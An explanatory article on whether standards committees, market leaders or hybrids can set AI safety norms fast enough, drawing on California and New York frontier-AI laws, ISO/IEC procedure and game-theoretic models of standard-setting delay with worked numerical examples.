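# Committees and markets as ways to set safety norms for fast-moving AI

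## What a safety norm is and who can set one

A safety norm for artificial intelligence (AI) is a shared rule about how companies test, protect, release or report on an AI system. Some norms are voluntary, such as a practice that several companies follow, while others are binding, such as a duty in a statute. Much of the current debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

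People can set a safety norm in two broad ways. Companies, governments and other interested parties can negotiate in a committee before anyone commits to a rule, which is how engineers settled many of the technical standards behind the internet. Or a leading company, a large buyer or an insurer can act first and others can follow. Economists have modelled and measured both ways since the 1980s, mostly for standards that let products work together. The questions here are whether committees that seek consensus can write safety norms fast enough to keep pace with frontier AI and, if not, what the alternatives can and cannot do.

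### Process norms and content norms

A duty to report incidents is one of the simpler safety norms. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law, a company that has trained a frontier model must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), critical safety incidents include loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), if either causes death or injury.

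Another norm might require every developer to test, before release, whether a new model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, and to hold the model back if it scores above a set level. California's AI laws set no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release, according to Moses (2026) in the forum post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

The reporting duty is a process norm. It sets what a company must do and by when, but not how safe the model has to be. The weapons test is a content norm, which sets the safety requirement itself, such as a particular test, a threshold or a required safeguard.

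SB 53 consists largely of process norms. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses them, and how it uses outside assessors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The company picks its own thresholds, but it must comply with the framework it publishes, so some of the content it writes becomes binding. It also may not make materially false statements about its compliance.

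Lawmakers have so far found content norms hard to enact. In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and the ability to shut a model down promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act removed that prohibition but kept the transparency and reporting duties. The amendment also dropped the requirement for a yearly independent audit. Because the audit was a process norm, resistance to content norms cannot fully explain these changes. Companies also object to processes that cost them money or expose them to outsiders.

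Still, requiring a published plan takes less agreement than requiring a threshold. People need only agree that companies should write down what they do, whereas a threshold requires them to agree on what is safe enough and how to measure it, and the measure may be out of date within a year. John Bailey argues similarly in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The weakness is that developers write the disclosures themselves. Moses thinks their risk reports have consistently underestimated threats and left out important information.

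California may now move towards setting the content of safety norms. In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would take over setting baseline standards from the companies, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations are not yet law. Even if the legislature adopts them, someone will have to write the tests, and legislatures seldom have the expertise. SB 53 already relies on standards written by others, since it requires a large developer's framework to explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

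### Four routes to a common standard

The economists Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe explained who can write compatibility standards that others will follow. These standards are the design rules that let products work together. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011) distinguishes competition in the market, negotiation, imposition, and the use of converters.

In market competition, companies launch rival designs, and each hopes that early sales will draw in everyone else. Blu-ray and HD-DVD, two formats for high-definition video discs, competed this way. Sony put a Blu-ray player in its PlayStation console to build a base of users, and film studios played a significant part in deciding which format won. Buyers who choose the losing format are worse off, and some wait to buy until they know the winner.

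Companies and other participants usually negotiate in a standards body, an organisation where they seek broad agreement on a design before endorsing it. Wi-Fi, for example, is based on IEEE 802.11, a standard set this way by the engineers' association IEEE.

A dominant player can also impose a standard. Apple decides which applications may run on an iPhone and on what terms, and the US Federal Communications Commission coordinated the country's switch from analogue to digital television. Imposing a standard can be fast and can end a deadlock, but the quality of the result depends on who is in charge. Farrell and Simcoe warn that governments may lack technical expertise, fall under the influence of the industry they regulate, or lock everyone into the design they happened to support.

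Converters make agreement on a single format unnecessary. For example, most media software opens several kinds of audio and video file, so nobody had to choose just one. A related solution is to join several systems at once, as shops do when they accept several payment cards. No single party then bears the full burden of switching, although a converter may work badly or a rival may block it.

Each of these has some counterpart in AI safety. A company can publish a testing method and see whether competitors copy it, a committee can negotiate one, and a government or a large customer can demand one. SB 53 even contains something close to a converter, since a developer may put the required information in its system card, the document it publishes to describe a model, instead of writing a separate report. Governments also follow leaders. New York's amended act uses the same thresholds of computing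 power and revenue as California's SB 53, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

A slightly different grouping of these possibilities is useful for safety norms. On the committee route, the parties negotiate a norm before anyone commits to it. On the market route, companies, buyers or insurers make separate decisions that others then follow, so this route includes a big customer that dictates terms to its suppliers. On the hybrid route, a committee negotiates while its members remain free to act alone. Governments can back a norm from any of these routes with law, or impose their own.

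Little is known about how often each route produces a standard. Farrell and Simcoe cite one count, by Biddle and colleagues, of about 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop computer. Individual companies had supplied 20 percent of them, informal industry consortia 44 percent and accredited standards bodies 36 percent. The count covers only one product, from an industry that depends unusually heavily on compatibility, but it suggests that negotiation is a common way to set technical rules. Standards bodies also write standards for other purposes. Compatibility standards made up roughly 43 percent of the 2006 catalogue of American National Standards, and much of the rest dealt with safety and measuring performance.

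Standards bodies usually cannot force anyone to comply, so they rely mainly on persuasion. Their approval signals that the members intend to adopt the standard, and it may convince other firms that everyone else will. Compliance becomes compulsory when a law or purchasing contract refers to the standard.

### How a formal committee works

The best-known formal procedure belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Other standards bodies have different procedures, but the AI Standards Hub's online introduction, *Standards at a glance*, finds the same broad stages in all of them. The steps below come from the current *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026). A "participating member" is a national body that has committed to working actively in the committee.

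| Stage | What happens | Time in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another entitled party proposes a standard. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and at least four or five must offer experts. | 12-week ballot, which the chair may cut to 8 |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a first draft. | No fixed period |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft. The committee responds to every comment and issues new drafts until its chair finds a consensus. | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
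| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft and may add technical comments. | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text. The committee skips this stage if it makes no technical changes after the enquiry. | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes the standard. | Within 6 weeks |

The default periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks if there is one committee draft and no vote is repeated. Drafting, meetings and argument take additional time. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though the committee may obtain one extension of up to 12 months. The committee must also cancel a project, or turn it into a different kind of document, if the standard is likely to arrive so late that companies will adopt some other solution.

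A committee may issue a Publicly Available Specification when the market has an urgent need. The specification can skip most of the earlier stages and requires a simple majority in an eight-week ballot. This is quicker than the usual process but requires less agreement.

### Consensus and the power to delay

A full standard requires consensus. ISO and IEC define this as general agreement in which no important interested group maintains its opposition on a substantive issue. The committee must also have tried to consider every party's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not be unanimous.

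The definition does not give a minority a veto. When someone objects persistently, the committee's leaders decide whether the objection comes from an important part of the interests concerned. If it does, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they may record the objection and carry on, but the objectors may appeal.

A minority can still make everyone else wait. The committee has to answer all of the minority's comments. If two participating members reject the secretariat's plan to revise a draft or send it to a vote, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting. If the meeting ends without agreement, another draft follows, with at least eight more weeks for comment. The later votes also protect minorities. A draft needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If forty national bodies vote,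 eleven can send the text back, provided they give technical reasons. Each of these protections has a sensible purpose, since a standard that an important group rejects may find few users. But they also let a participant who wants a delay for private reasons get one while appearing merely careful.

Economists call the usual private reason vested interest, meaning how much more a participant gains if its own proposal wins than if a rival's does. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, express it as a ratio. Let *W* be the winner's share of the benefit from a standard and *L* the loser's share. Vested interest is then

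*v* = (*W* − *L*) / *L*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would gain 30 if the committee chose its safety test and 20 if the committee chose an equally good test from a competitor. Its vested interest, *v*, is the difference of 10 divided by 20, or 0.5. The company would gain nothing if the committee chose no test, so it would still prefer the competitor's test to none. But it has a reason to hold out, because the competitor may give in first. If *v* were 0, the company would not care whose test won, and the committee could pick the better one.

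Companies can have a vested interest in a standard for several reasons. A company that has already built and sold products based on one design wants a standard that doesn't require it to rebuild them. A company that is ahead in development wants a standard it can implement immediately, while its rivals have reason to stall until they catch up. Farrell and Simcoe point to accounts of this during the development of Wi-Fi. A company that owns a patented technique can charge everyone who uses a standard that includes it. In AI safety, the most likely equivalent of an existing product is an evaluation that a company already runs on its own models, with staff and software set up for it.

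These interests do more harm when quality is hard to measure, because participants then discount what a sponsor says about its own proposal and resolve fewer disagreements by argument. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are likely to have this problem. Committee membership can make it worse. Taking part requires spending on fees, staff time and travel, so the firms with the most at stake tend to be over-represented, while those who would merely benefit from a good standard leave the work to others.

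In other kinds of negotiation, firms might pay the reluctant party to agree. Standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because deals among competitors could breach antitrust law and partly because the payments would reward people for submitting weak proposals in order to be bought off. Members can often compromise, for instance by leaving parts of a design optional, but at some point the committee may have to choose one proposal over another. The choice then becomes a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, to its own detriment, until one concedes. Farrell and Simcoe report that the IEC's standards took 87 months on average to develop, according to its annual report for 1991, and that by 1999 the organisation was claiming to finish a fifth of them in under three years. Those figures include time spent on both bargaining and administration, and they predate the present 36-month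 limit.

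## A model of the slow committee and the fast market

A committee that argues for years may still serve its members better than a market in which they rush ahead with incompatible designs. Farrell and Saloner (1988) first modeled this comparison in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*. They consider two firms that want a common standard, although each prefers its own. In the committee, the firms negotiate before either makes an irrevocable choice. In the market, they don't negotiate, and they reach a common standard only if one commits and the other follows.

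Farrell and Saloner find that the committee is more likely than the market to produce a common standard but takes longer. It also leaves the firms better off on average, even accounting for the delay. They then consider a hybrid, in which the firms negotiate but either may go ahead alone. In their model the hybrid improves on the committee, even though one might expect the freedom to act alone to undermine the negotiations.

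### Two firms and two standards

This numerical example is a simplified version of the model, made for this reference with invented payoffs. Two firms, A and B, each have a proposal for a standard, which could be a file format or a safety test. If both adopt the same proposal, the firm that made it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they commit to different proposals, both get 0. Each year of delay reduces the value of a payoff by 10 percent, so a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 today.

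Each firm's vested interest is therefore 0.5, as in the earlier example of two competing safety tests.

The firms could toss a coin immediately. Each would then have an even chance of getting 3 or 2, for an expected payoff of 2.5, which is the most they can both expect. But standards bodies may find it awkward to commit to a random choice, and a firm that thinks its rival is about to give in has no reason to agree to one.

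Talking may not settle the matter either. Besen and Saloner (1988) point out in *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services* that participants tend to exaggerate when their preferences differ. A firm may insist that it will never follow its rival even though it would.

### Holding out in the committee

Suppose the firms can agree on either proposal at any moment, but neither may adopt one alone. In the working-paper version of their study, Farrell and Saloner explain that this rule prevents incompatible adoption. But a firm can then get its own standard only by waiting for the other to concede. The result is a war of attrition, a kind of model that evolutionary biologists first used to study conflict (Levin, *Wars of Attrition*, 2004).

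Firm A has to decide whether to concede now or hold out a little longer. Let *a* be the winner's payoff, *b* the loser's payoff and *r* the yearly rate at which waiting destroys value. If A holds out for a short time *dt*, it postpones the *b* that it could have had, which costs it *rb* × *dt*. But B may concede in that time, and then A gains an extra *a* − *b*. If B concedes at a rate of λ per year, the chance of this is λ × *dt*. The cost and the expected gain are equal when

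λ(*a* − *b*) = *rb*, or λ = *rb* / (*a* − *b*).

A would always hold out if B conceded at a higher rate and would give up at once if B conceded at a lower one, so A is willing to do either only at this rate. The same reasoning applies to B. Each firm therefore concedes at a time the other cannot predict.

A loss of 10 percent a year corresponds to a continuous rate *r* of about 0.105. Each firm then concedes at a rate of 0.105 × 2 / 1, or about 0.21 a year. Either firm can end the contest by conceding, so the contest ends at twice that rate, 0.42 a year, and lasts an average of 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4 years. Roughly one contest in eight lasts more than five years.

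Each firm expects a payoff of 2 whether it concedes immediately or holds out. A coin toss would have given each an expected payoff of 2.5, so arguing lowers each firm's expected payoff by 0.5.

Since the vested interest *v* is (*a* − *b*) / *b*, the rate of concession is *r* / *v*, so doubling the vested interest doubles the average wait. If the winner got 4 and the loser 1, the contest would last 14 years on average and each firm's expected payoff would be only 1.

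This solution assumes that neither firm looks more likely to give in. If everyone expects B to concede, B does so at once. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that this outcome may fit industries with an obvious leader, as IBM once was in computers and AT&T in American telecommunications. The leader then gets its way quickly, whether or not it has the better proposal.

### Rushing in the market

Now suppose the firms don't negotiate. Once a year, starting immediately, each decides whether to commit to its own proposal or wait. If only one commits, the other follows at once. If both commit, they clash and the game ends. If neither does, they face the same choice a year later.

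This is a pre-emption game, in which each side wants to commit first but both lose if they commit to different things at once. Farrell and Simcoe call it the "grab-the-dollar" game, another name economists use for it.

Let *p* be the chance that a firm commits in a given year, and *V* the payoff it expects at the start of that year. A firm that commits gets 3 if its rival waits and 0 if its rival commits too, so it expects 3(1 − *p*). A firm that waits gets 2 if its rival commits. Otherwise it is back where it started a year later, which is worth 0.9*V*. Again each firm must be willing to do either, so both choices must be worth *V*:

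*V* = 3(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.9*V*.

Substituting 3(1 − *p*) for *V* on the right gives

3(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 2.7(1 − *p*)².

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.416, the probability that each firm commits in a given year. Each firm's expected payoff is 3 × 0.584, or about 1.75.

In any year that the contest is still open, both firms commit with probability 0.416², or about 17 percent, and exactly one commits with probability 2 × 0.416 × 0.584, or about 49 percent. The remaining 34 percent is the probability that both wait. Of the contests that end, about 26 percent (17 out of every 66) end in a clash. The average wait is only about half a year.

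A coin toss would give each firm 2.5. Relative to that, each firm in the market loses about 0.66 to clashes and 0.09 to delay, while each firm in the committee loses 0.50 to delay and nothing to clashes. The market is much faster, but in this example firms lose more to clashes than they save on delay.

### How timing changes the ranking

The comparison so far is somewhat unfair to the market, because the committee can settle at any moment while the market moves once a year. Suppose instead that the committee also meets only once a year. At each meeting, each firm either insists on its own proposal or gives way, and the firms agree only if exactly one gives way. Each firm now expects 1.96, which is slightly worse than before but still better than the market with yearly moves.

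Frequent moves help the market more. When moves are so close together that waiting for the next one barely reduces a firm's payoff, the 2.7 in the equation above becomes 3, and the solution is *p* = 1/3 at each move. Both firms commit with probability 1/9 and exactly one commits with probability 4/9, so one contest in five ends in a clash. Each firm expects 3 × 2/3, or 2, the same as in the committee that can settle at any time.

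| Method | How often firms can act | Contests that clash | Average wait | Each firm expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Immediately | 0% | None | 2.50 |
| Committee | At any moment | 0% | 2.4 years | 2.00 |
| Committee | Yearly | 0% | 2.7 years | 1.96 |
| Market | Yearly | 26% | 6 months | 1.75 |
| Market | Monthly | 21% | Under 1 month | 1.97 |
| Market | Almost continuously | 20% | Almost none | 2.00 |

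When a committee and a market can act equally often, the committee does better, but its advantage shrinks to nothing as the interval between actions shortens. In practice, companies can often act more frequently than committees meet. A market that moves monthly does about as well as a committee that meets yearly.

Administrative delay can shift the comparison further toward the market. If the two firms settled their argument but then had to wait through the 38 weeks of default voting and comment periods at ISO and IEC, each would expect a payoff of 1.85 from a committee that can settle at any time. The committee would still do better than the market with yearly moves, but not better than the one with monthly moves.

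If each year of delay reduces payoffs by 20 percent instead of 10, the committee's members concede sooner, after 1.1 years on average, and each still expects a payoff of 2. Farrell and Simcoe likewise found, in their own model of a committee, that the size of the loss from delay affects how long the members argue but not what they expect to gain. In the market with yearly moves, the firms become less willing to wait another year, so they clash in 30 percent of contests and expect only 1.62. Urgency therefore does not by itself favour the market in this model. But this result applies only to delay that the negotiators can end by conceding, not to the 38 weeks of procedure.

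The committee's advantage also depends on firms being able to lock themselves into different standards before either can react to the other. *Co-Opetition and Prelaunch in Standard-Setting for Developing Technologies* (Kretschmer and Muehlfeld, 2006) presents a related model in which, if two firms try to commit at the same moment, each has an even chance of getting in first. With that rule in the present example, both firms would try to commit immediately and each would expect a payoff of 2.5, so the market would easily beat the committee.

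Making a clash less harmful helps less than it seems, because firms in the yearly market would take more risks. If each firm got 1 from a clash instead of 0, they would clash in 40 percent of contests, and each would expect a payoff of 1.86, still less than in the committee.

### Letting members act alone

A hybrid gives the firms two chances to coordinate in each period, one in the committee and one in the market. Kretschmer and Muehlfeld cite this as the reason for Farrell and Saloner's result. Firms agree more often than in the market alone, and faster than in the committee alone. They can still clash if both go ahead at the same time.

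The example can include a simple hybrid. Each year the firms hold a meeting under the rules above. If the meeting fails, each may commit to its own proposal or wait for next year's meeting. Let *c* be the chance that a firm gives way at the meeting, and *U* what it expects if the meeting fails. A firm must be equally willing to give way or insist at the meeting, and equally willing to commit or wait afterwards:

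*V* = *cU* + 2(1 − *c*) = 3*c* + (1 − *c*)*U*

*U* = 3(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.9*V*.

The solution is *c* ≈ 0.10 and *p* ≈ 0.38. Of all contests, 27 percent are settled at a meeting, 56 percent are settled when one firm decides to go ahead, and 17 percent end in a clash. The average wait is about half a year, as in the market, and each firm's expected payoff is 1.99. With yearly moves, the hybrid therefore does slightly better than the committee (1.96) and much better than the market (1.75).

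The hybrid gets most of its speed from members who act alone. It has fewer clashes than the market partly because meetings settle some contests first. Firms are also a little less eager to commit, since they can wait for another meeting.

The hybrid's gain over the committee is small and depends on the committee's procedure. Suppose that when both firms give way at the same meeting, the committee tosses a coin instead of adjourning. Each firm then gets 2.09 from the committee and 2.07 from the hybrid. Firms in the hybrid can act alone, so they lose less when a meeting fails and give way less often. Farrell and Saloner's finding that unilateral action improves the committee usefully corrects the view that it must do harm, but the finding doesn't hold for all committees.

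Farrell and Saloner also find that the hybrid behaves more like a committee when coordination matters more relative to the conflict over which standard to choose. If the winner gets 2.6 and the loser 2.4 in the example, firms have little reason to fight. Meetings then settle 72 percent of contests instead of 27 percent, and less than 3 percent end in a clash.

The compact disc shows how a commitment made outside a committee can help the committee reach a decision. In Kretschmer and Muehlfeld's account, Philips and Sony developed the disc together while JVC and its parent company, Matsushita, worked on a competing technology. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry scheduled a conference for spring 1981 to set a standard. Philips and Sony published their specification before the conference met, and JVC and Matsushita then announced that they would support it. The conference approved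 both technologies, but JVC never manufactured its own for consumers. The process took less than three years from the start of intensive development, which Kretschmer and Muehlfeld contrast with an average of seven years for an IEEE standard.

Committing early stopped Philips and Sony from improving the design further. Kretschmer and Muehlfeld see the main trade-off as that a firm's technology improves the longer it waits, but its rival also has more time to commit first. The compact disc is a famous success, so it doesn't show how often the same tactic ends in two incompatible products.

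Members may also act in the market without intending to leave the committee. Besen and Saloner expect firms to promote their own products during negotiations so that others will believe their threats to go it alone. This could speed up a concession or leave both sides with more invested in their own designs. Farrell and Simcoe are cautious about combining committees and markets for similar reasons. Either the committee or the market may reach a stalemate, and a firm that can always turn to the market may choose the wrong system or strand its investment.

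### Where the model fits

The model applies to only some disagreements. Besen and Saloner sort standard-setting into four cases by how much the parties want any common standard and how strongly each prefers a particular one.

| | Weak preference for one standard | Strong preference for one standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong interest in having a standard** | Coordination: the parties mainly need to exchange information | Conflict: the parties take part eagerly but disagree on the choice |
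| **Weak interest in having a standard** | Public good: everyone benefits, but nobody finds it worth doing the work | Private good: the likely result is stalemate, unless one firm dominates or some firms pay others to agree |

Farrell and Saloner's model applies when firms prefer different standards. When those preferences are weak, a committee can work well without a war of attrition. Early car manufacturers, for example, all stood to gain from compatible parts, and many paid the costs of helping to set standards. Such an agreement is self-enforcing because no firm gains by departing from it alone.

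Some firms don't want a common standard. Besen and Saloner give the example of Ashton-Tate, a software company that tried to prevent its dBase language from becoming an industry standard. Because it had a large share of the market, it had less to gain from compatibility than its rivals did. In the 3-2-0 example, a firm always prefers its rival's standard to none, so it will eventually concede. A firm like Ashton-Tate may have no reason to concede, and the freedom to act alone may let it avoid a common standard.

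The example assumes that the two proposals are equally good even in a conflict, which is why a coin toss does so well. If one proposal is better, a coin toss may pick the wrong one, and a long argument may be worthwhile if it helps the better proposal win. Farrell and Simcoe later added this possibility to the model. Quality can also change while the parties wait. Belleflamme (2000) models a choice between a mature standard already on the market and a formal one that is still improving. The outcome depends partly on how good the formal standard has become by the end, so a slow committee may produce a better standard than a fast one.

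Either of two firms can end the argument by conceding, but most committees have more than two members. In a committee of ten, a firm that concedes may gain nothing until enough of the others do the same, while the delay keeps hurting it. This weakens its reason to concede first, and delays can become very long if the rules require almost everyone to agree. Rules that allow a committee to proceed over some objections reduce this problem, as Besen and Saloner note in explaining why standards bodies seldom insist on unanimity.

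The model also includes only the two firms' payoffs. It leaves out customers who put off buying the product until the firms agree, and anyone the product harms in the meantime. Even if a year's delay harms the public far more than it harms the firms, they may still argue for 2.4 years on average, because only their own losses give them a reason to stop.

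## When to cut a committee's argument short

In the 3-2-0 example the two proposals were equally good, so the delay achieved nothing. Farrell and Simcoe dropped that assumption in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, which they circulated in 2009 and published in 2012. In their model, each company knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. The company with the better proposal holds out longer and wins, so the committee adopts the better standard. But the harm from the delay may outweigh the benefit of the better standard.

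### Why the better proposal holds out longer

If the committee adopts a proposal of quality *q*, its sponsor gets *W* × *q* and the other company gets *L* × *q*, where *W* is larger than *L*. The companies cannot pay each other or merge their proposals, and each prefers either proposal to no standard.

A company that concedes gets a share of its rival's proposal, and a company that wins gets a share of its own. A better proposal therefore raises a company's payoff from winning but not from conceding, so the company holds out longer. Its concession time, *t*(*q*), increases with the quality *q* of its proposal.

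We can find *t*(*q*) from the choice a company faces when it is about to concede. A rival with a worse proposal would already have conceded, so the rival's quality must be at least *q*. Let *G*(*q*) be the average quality of proposals at least that good. If the company concedes now, it expects a payoff of *L* × *G*(*q*). If it waits a further *dt*, the delay reduces the value of that payoff by *r* × *L* × *G*(*q*) × *dt*, where *r* is again the yearly rate at which waiting destroys value.

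In return, the rival may concede first. The only rivals who would do so in that short time are those with a quality just above *q*, between *q* and *q* + *dq*. Let *h*(*q*) × *dq* be the chance that the rival is one of them. The company would then get *W* × *q* by winning, whereas conceding to this rival would have brought it *L* × *q*. It is willing to concede at exactly this moment if the cost of waiting equals the expected gain:

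*r* *L* *G*(*q*) *dt* = (*W* − *L*) *q* *h*(*q*) *dq*.

Vested interest, *v*, is (*W* − *L*) / *L*, so dividing both sides by *r* *L* *G*(*q*) gives

*dt* = (*v* / *r*) × [*q* *h*(*q*) / *G*(*q*)] × *dq*.

This is the extra time for which a slightly better proposal holds out. The remaining step is to add up these extra times, starting from the worst possible proposal, which concedes immediately. Let *K*(*q*) be *G*(*q*) multiplied by the probability that a proposal is at least as good as *q*. For the worst proposal, *K* is simply the mean quality of all proposals. As *q* rises by *dq*, *K* shrinks by the proportion *q* *h*(*q*) *dq* / *G*(*q*), which is the same expression as in the equation for *dt*. Small proportional changes add up to a change in the logarithm, so

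*t*(*q*) = (*v* / *r*) × [log of mean quality − log *K*(*q*)].

Suppose, with invented figures, that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the winner's share is 2, the loser's is 1, and waiting destroys value at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. Vested interest is then 1. A fraction 1 − *q* of proposals are better than *q*, and their average quality is (1 + *q*) / 2, so *K*(*q*) is (1 − *q*²) / 2. The mean is 1/2. The formula becomes

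*t*(*q*) = −10 ln(1 − *q*²).

A company whose proposal has a quality of 0.5 holds out for 2.9 years, and one whose proposal has a quality of 0.8 holds out for 10.2 years. A contest between two companies ends when the one with the worse proposal concedes, so the average contest lasts only about 2.3 years. If a third company makes a proposal and two of the three must concede, the average rises to 4.4 years.

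The argument is most wasteful when both proposals are good. If their qualities are 0.8 and 0.85, the committee argues for 10.2 years, and the delay reduces the value of the better standard to 0.31. A coin toss on the first day would give the committee a standard worth 0.825 on average.

### The best time to stop

Suppose a tie-breaker with no stake in either proposal is allowed to end the argument by picking one at random. The tie-breaker cannot judge quality. Waiting improves the random choice because the weakest proposals drop out first, but it also delays the standard.

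Once every proposal worse than *q* has dropped out, a random pick has an expected quality of *G*(*q*). Waiting for slightly better proposals to drop out raises that average by *h*(*q*) × [*G*(*q*) − *q*] × *dq*. The delay costs *r* × *G*(*q*) × *dt*, which by the equation for *dt* equals *v* × *q* × *h*(*q*) × *dq*. The tie-breaker should therefore keep waiting as long as

*G*(*q*) > (1 + *v*) *q*.

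In the example, the two sides are equal at *q\** = 1 / (1 + 2*v*). With a vested interest of 1, this is one third, and a company with a proposal of that quality concedes after about 14 months. By then one company has conceded in five of nine contests. In the other four, the tie-breaker chooses at random, knowing that both proposals have a quality above one third. The average wait falls from 27 months to about 9.

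Since 1 + *v* equals *W* / *L*, the condition also means that *L* × *G*(*q*) exceeds *W* × *q*, so a company about to concede would rather lose than win immediately, because its rival's proposal is probably much better. After 14 months, the companies still in the contest would rather win, and they delay the standard mostly to get the larger share.

For the same reason, the companies behave the same way even if they expect the tie-breaker to act at 14 months. A company with a proposal worse than one third does not want to win a coin toss, so it still concedes beforehand, while a company with a better proposal waits for the toss.

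The table gives results for other levels of vested interest. The last two columns show the expected quality of the standard, reduced for delay. On this measure, a coin toss on the first day scores 0.50, and choosing the better proposal immediately would score 0.67.

| Vested interest | Tie-breaker stops when the weakest remaining quality is | Time of the stop | Argument to the end | With the tie-breaker |
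|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 14 months | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 17 months | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 14 months | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 10 months | 0.46 | 0.55 |

As companies' vested interest rises, the tie-breaker should always stop the argument at a lower quality. It should usually stop earlier too, except when vested interest is small, because companies then concede so quickly that the tie-breaker can be selective. In this example, the best stopping date moves later until vested interest reaches about one third, and earlier after that. Above about 1.4, even a coin toss on the first day does better than arguing to the end.

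When to cut an argument short also depends on how much proposals vary in quality. For one family of distributions, in which a few proposals are far better than the rest, Farrell and Simcoe find that the tie-breaker should act either immediately or never. If exceptional proposals are common enough relative to vested interest, the tie-breaker should let the committee finish its argument.

These calculations again leave out users, who may care more about getting a standard soon than about getting the best one. If so, a tie-breaker acting for them should step in earlier.

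### Who can break a tie

Farrell and Simcoe suggest three real-world counterparts to the tie-breaker. A government agency may have to choose by a fixed date but be willing to accept an industry agreement reached before then. A neutral committee member may hold the deciding vote. Or a large customer or dominant firm may adopt one proposal, creating a market for it without the committee. The agency can announce its date in advance, but the other two are unlikely to commit to one.

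Some standards bodies try to include neutral members on their committees. The American National Standards Institute, for example, does not let any single interest category, such as producers or users, form a majority of a committee. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Suen and colleagues, 2018), a theoretical study of how long committees deliberate, finds that all members of a balanced committee would rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop than follow a rule such as unanimity. But a user or an academic may also stand to gain from a particular proposal, in which case they would not be a neutral tie-breaker.

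Powerful outsiders have sometimes hurried a committee along. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe mention CableLabs, an industry consortium that developed the DOCSIS standard for cable modems, and the US stimulus law of 2009, which paid doctors to adopt standardised electronic medical records without specifying the technology.

Farrell and Simcoe have doubts about tossing a coin openly. Companies may refuse to adopt a standard that everyone knows was chosen by chance. People may also submit poor proposals if every proposal has a fair chance of winning. A company that knows its proposal is good will oppose the coin toss, so a committee would have to agree on the rule before its members know what they will propose. Taken literally, the model implies that a large committee could accept any proposal with two votes, since a company that has conceded could serve as the tie-breaker.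 Farrell and Simcoe reject this rule because it would be easy to manipulate when coalitions of different sizes back the proposals.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, has published experimental rules for deadlocks. Hardie (2004), in *Alternative Decision Making Processes for Consensus-Blocked Decisions in the IETF*, sets out four methods:

- Five volunteers from outside the working group rank the proposals. They must not have written to its mailing list in the past year, and they have a month, which any of them may extend by two weeks.
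- A mixed team does the same, with one representative of each proposal, five outsiders and a chair.
- One member of the working group, drawn by lot from those who volunteer, makes the choice alone.
- The group makes a random choice.

The rules reserve the fourth method for questions with no technical content, such as which of several equivalent labels to use. A group may apply it to competing technical proposals only in extraordinary circumstances and with the IETF steering group's approval.

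The outside team is probably better than the tie-breaker in the model because its members read the proposals before choosing. The third method is closer to a coin toss than it looks, because if most of the volunteers already support one side, each proposal's chance of winning depends on how many volunteers its supporters can recruit. Hardie warns that people may game the procedures. The first step is also awkward, since a group that cannot reach consensus must reach rough consensus on using one of these methods.

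### Deadlines and last-minute concessions

A deadline limits the delay, and it may also change how companies behave as it approaches. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a deadline later than the tie-breaker's best date is wasteful. Some companies that would have conceded before the deadline wait for the coin toss instead. A deadline earlier than the best date causes a burst of concessions when it arrives. If neither company concedes then, the tie-breaker will be tempted to allow more time, and companies that foresee this have less reason to concede.

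In the 2009 draft, Farrell and Simcoe could not tell whether an early deadline would be worthwhile if the tie-breaker could commit to it. It would be in the example with a vested interest of 1. Suppose the tie-breaker asks both companies at the same time on the first day whether they withdraw, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. Companies with a quality below one quarter withdraw. The expected value of the standard is 0.59, compared with 0.57 when the tie-breaker waits 14 months. This result depends on the tie-breaker actually tossing the coin rather than reopening the discussion.

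*Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) studies deadlines in a similar model, and one of its examples is the choice of an industry standard. Each side's proposal is either high or low quality, and at most one is high. If time runs out, a coin toss decides between them. A company with a high-quality proposal never concedes, while one with a low-quality proposal may concede gradually at first and then stop conceding as the deadline nears.

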